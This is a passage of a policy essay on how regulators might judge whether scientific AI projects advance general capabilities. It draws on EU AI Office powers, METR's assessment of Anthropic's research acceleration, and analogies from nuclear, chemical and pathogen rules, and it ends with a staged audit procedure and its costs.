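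Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's parameters, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep the test questions private.

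The Commission must also consider an expert's ties to developers, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols.

For a science exemption, the main gap is that Article 92 applies only to general-purpose models. A laboratory could argue that its chemistry model isn't one, or that the research exemption applies, and the dispute would then be about the same question the evaluation was supposed to help answer. The regulation's examples of access also mention only the model and the system that runs it, not training data or intermediate copies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a separate power to request information, which the office would use to learn how a developer trained its model. Developers who refuse or give misleading answers can be fined.

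These powers are new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with these powers had 36 staff and could seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

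### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to a full audit of progress in AI capabilities took place at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and published its findings in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

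According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

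METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main published measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Measurement | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
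| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that estimate substantially uncertain.

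Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

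Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about the pace of a developer's progress if they get enough data, and they can correct what the developer tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A regulator who had read only the public version would have had a less accurate picture.

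Even good access left some questions open. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. The confidence interval includes 2, so this measurement alone can't show whether the company was above or below the threshold. More test questions wouldn't fix that, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of analysis. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the disagreement.

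A chemistry project would be easier to judge in one important way. METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers didn't use AI, but a chemistry laboratory has its base model for comparison, and somebody can afford at least a small control run.

METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. It took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The amount a company chooses to hide can vary a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A regulator needs a legal right to the evidence, even if the public sees only part of it.

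### How nuclear, chemical and biological rules draw the line

Other regimes also have to separate useful work from dangerous work that looks much the same.

Nuclear inspectors can take a sample of uranium and measure how much of it is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Any competent laboratory will get nearly the same answer. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power stations mostly use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Inspectors classify uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent.

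A compute threshold is the AI counterpart to a limit on uranium enrichment, but a poor one. Enrichment is a property of the material that goes into the bomb, and the physics doesn't change, whereas better algorithms keep letting developers train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. Scores on general benchmarks would be a closer counterpart to enrichment if they didn't depend so much on the prompt and the token limit.

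The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies have toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, as long as the types and amounts fit those purposes. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A plastics factory can justify having tonnes of phosgene by showing where it goes, which a warehouse with no customers can't do.

A regulator could copy the second half of that test and ask whether the training data fits the stated purpose. But a purpose test would miss a model that becomes more general even though the chemists training it are sincere about their purpose. According to Scher, the convention's strongest inspection power lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member country, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used it.

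US rules on dangerous pathogens come closest to the AI proviso because they depend on the expected result of the research. In May 2025, the White House adopted a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, and promised new restrictions within a few months (Reason, 2025). The new policy appeared in July 2026. It replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

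The definition in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the reconstruction of an extinct agent. The government won't fund research that meets this definition. An independent body reviews projects that might meet it and can recommend funding for those that don't.

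虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over new US rules on high-risk pathogen research, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involved antibodies. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter rules, said the policy could be both too lax and too strict. If critics are right about the tuberculosis projects, many of these early suspensions blocked work that should have been allowed.

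The MIRI proviso has the same basic form but is vaguer, because it refers to one undefined outcome, while the pathogen policy lists seven. An AI regulator could improve on it by naming specific outcomes, such as a gain of more than 2 percentage points over a well-elicited base model on a fixed set of reasoning tasks, or a method that cuts the compute needed to train a general model by a stated fraction.

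AI regulators can wait for the result of an experiment more safely than virology reviewers can. A virus that has become more transmissible is dangerous as soon as it exists, so a reviewer has to predict the result before the experiment is run. A small chemistry model does little harm on a laboratory's own computers, so the regulator can let the laboratory train it, forbid its release, and measure the result.

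### A staged procedure

The following procedure draws on these sources, but none of the works discussed here proposes it in this form, and no government uses it.

In the first stage, the laboratory registers its plan and declares the facts that decide whether it is exempt. It gets an exemption within days if the project doesn't start from a general language model, train on such a model's answers, use large amounts of general text, or introduce a method that would also run on text. Inspectors check a random sample of these declarations.

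In stage 2, the measurement stage, other laboratories may train their models but not release them yet. The regulator tests the base model and the finished one on private questions. It grants a temporary exemption if the whole confidence interval for the gain is below the threshold. If the project has a new method, a reviewer checks whether something equally good is already public. If not, the regulator tries the method on small language models of several sizes.

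Stage 3 is a full audit. The regulator examines the code, data, intermediate copies of the model and compute logs, and interviews staff separately. If it still can't explain a capability gain, it orders a control run. It also reviews any new method before publication. At the end, it can exempt the project, allow it under monitoring or refuse it.

Ether0 would go to Stage 2 because it started from Mistral-Small and was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors would have to work around its tendency to answer with molecules, perhaps by giving it and its base model the same brief general training. Its store of useful problems would probably pass, since other researchers had already reduced the same wasted training in a different way.

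There is no good count of how many scientific AI projects would apply, or how many start from a language model, but invented figures can illustrate the workload. Suppose 300 of the same 1,000 projects as before fail the quick check, including 18 of the 20 that would advance general capabilities. Suppose also that Stages 2 and 3 each catch 80 percent of the projects they should and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others.

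| Stage | Projects | Of these, would advance general capabilities | Assumed work per project | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared facts | 1,000 | 20 | Half a day | 100 person-weeks |
| 2. Measurement | 300 | 18 | 2 weeks | 600 person-weeks |
| 3. Full audit | About 28 | About 14 | 27.5 weeks | 770 person-weeks |

METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, and this estimate assumes the same for each full audit. Most chemistry laboratories are far smaller than Anthropic, so their audits would probably take less work. At 46 working weeks a year, the total comes to about 32 full-time staff, slightly fewer than the AI Office's unit has. Auditing all 1,000 projects would take about 600 staff.

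The regulator would refuse about 11 of the 20 projects it was looking for and one harmless project. It would wrongly exempt about nine: two at the first stage, four at the second and three at the third. Lowering the threshold for a full audit would catch more of these projects but require more auditors. The assumed error rates are probably too low for new methods, because their value may not show up in small experiments.

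The staffing estimate depends heavily on how many projects use language models. If 600 projects failed the quick check instead of 300, the regulator would need about 54 people. The share of projects using language models may well rise, since a model is more useful to scientists if it can read papers and explain its suggestions.

### Cost, secrecy and academic freedom

A full audit may be too much for a university group. A control run for the last stage of ether0's training would take another 36,864 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and a small group might have no one to spare for weeks of interviews. That is a good reason not to audit everyone. Under the staged procedure, most projects would only submit a form, and only those in a full audit might need a control run. The regulator could pay for that run, because the public benefits from the result.

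Delay may burden laboratories more than computing costs do. A group that waits six months for a decision could lose its staff to other projects. Letting it train and use its model internally during the review removes much of that burden, though it couldn't share the model with collaborators elsewhere.

Protecting a laboratory's secrets is harder, because its data may be worth more than its model, and an inspector who has seen one company's training method could take it to another. Automated review that reports only compliance findings would help, as would testing the model on the laboratory's own computers. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspection systems without safeguards could leak sensitive information or concentrate power.

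Publishing the evidence could also speed up other developers. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions, and it would apply equally to a chemistry project whose new method helps general models. The more clearly a regulator explained why it had refused such a project an exemption, the more it would help people use the method. The regulator would therefore have to give its full reasons to a court or legislative committee and publish a shorter version, which would give outside scientists less chance to find its mistakes.

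The academic freedom objection applies most strongly to review before publication. Computer scientists often share code as they write it, and a rule that made them wait would change how the field operates. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall argued that the pathogen policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease. Vague AI rules could have the same effect on machine learning in science, because a cautious university would tell its researchers to avoid anything that might count as general.

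Defenders of publication review can reply that scientists already accept prior review when other people bear the risk, as in clinical trials. The regulator could also review only new methods that would run on text and have reached a full audit, and let researchers publish if it missed a deadline. These limits would exempt most papers, but they wouldn't prevent an official from using the power to suppress inconvenient work, a danger Scher acknowledges. An independent appeal would give researchers some protection, but judges would need technical advisers, and many qualified advisers would have worked for AI developers.
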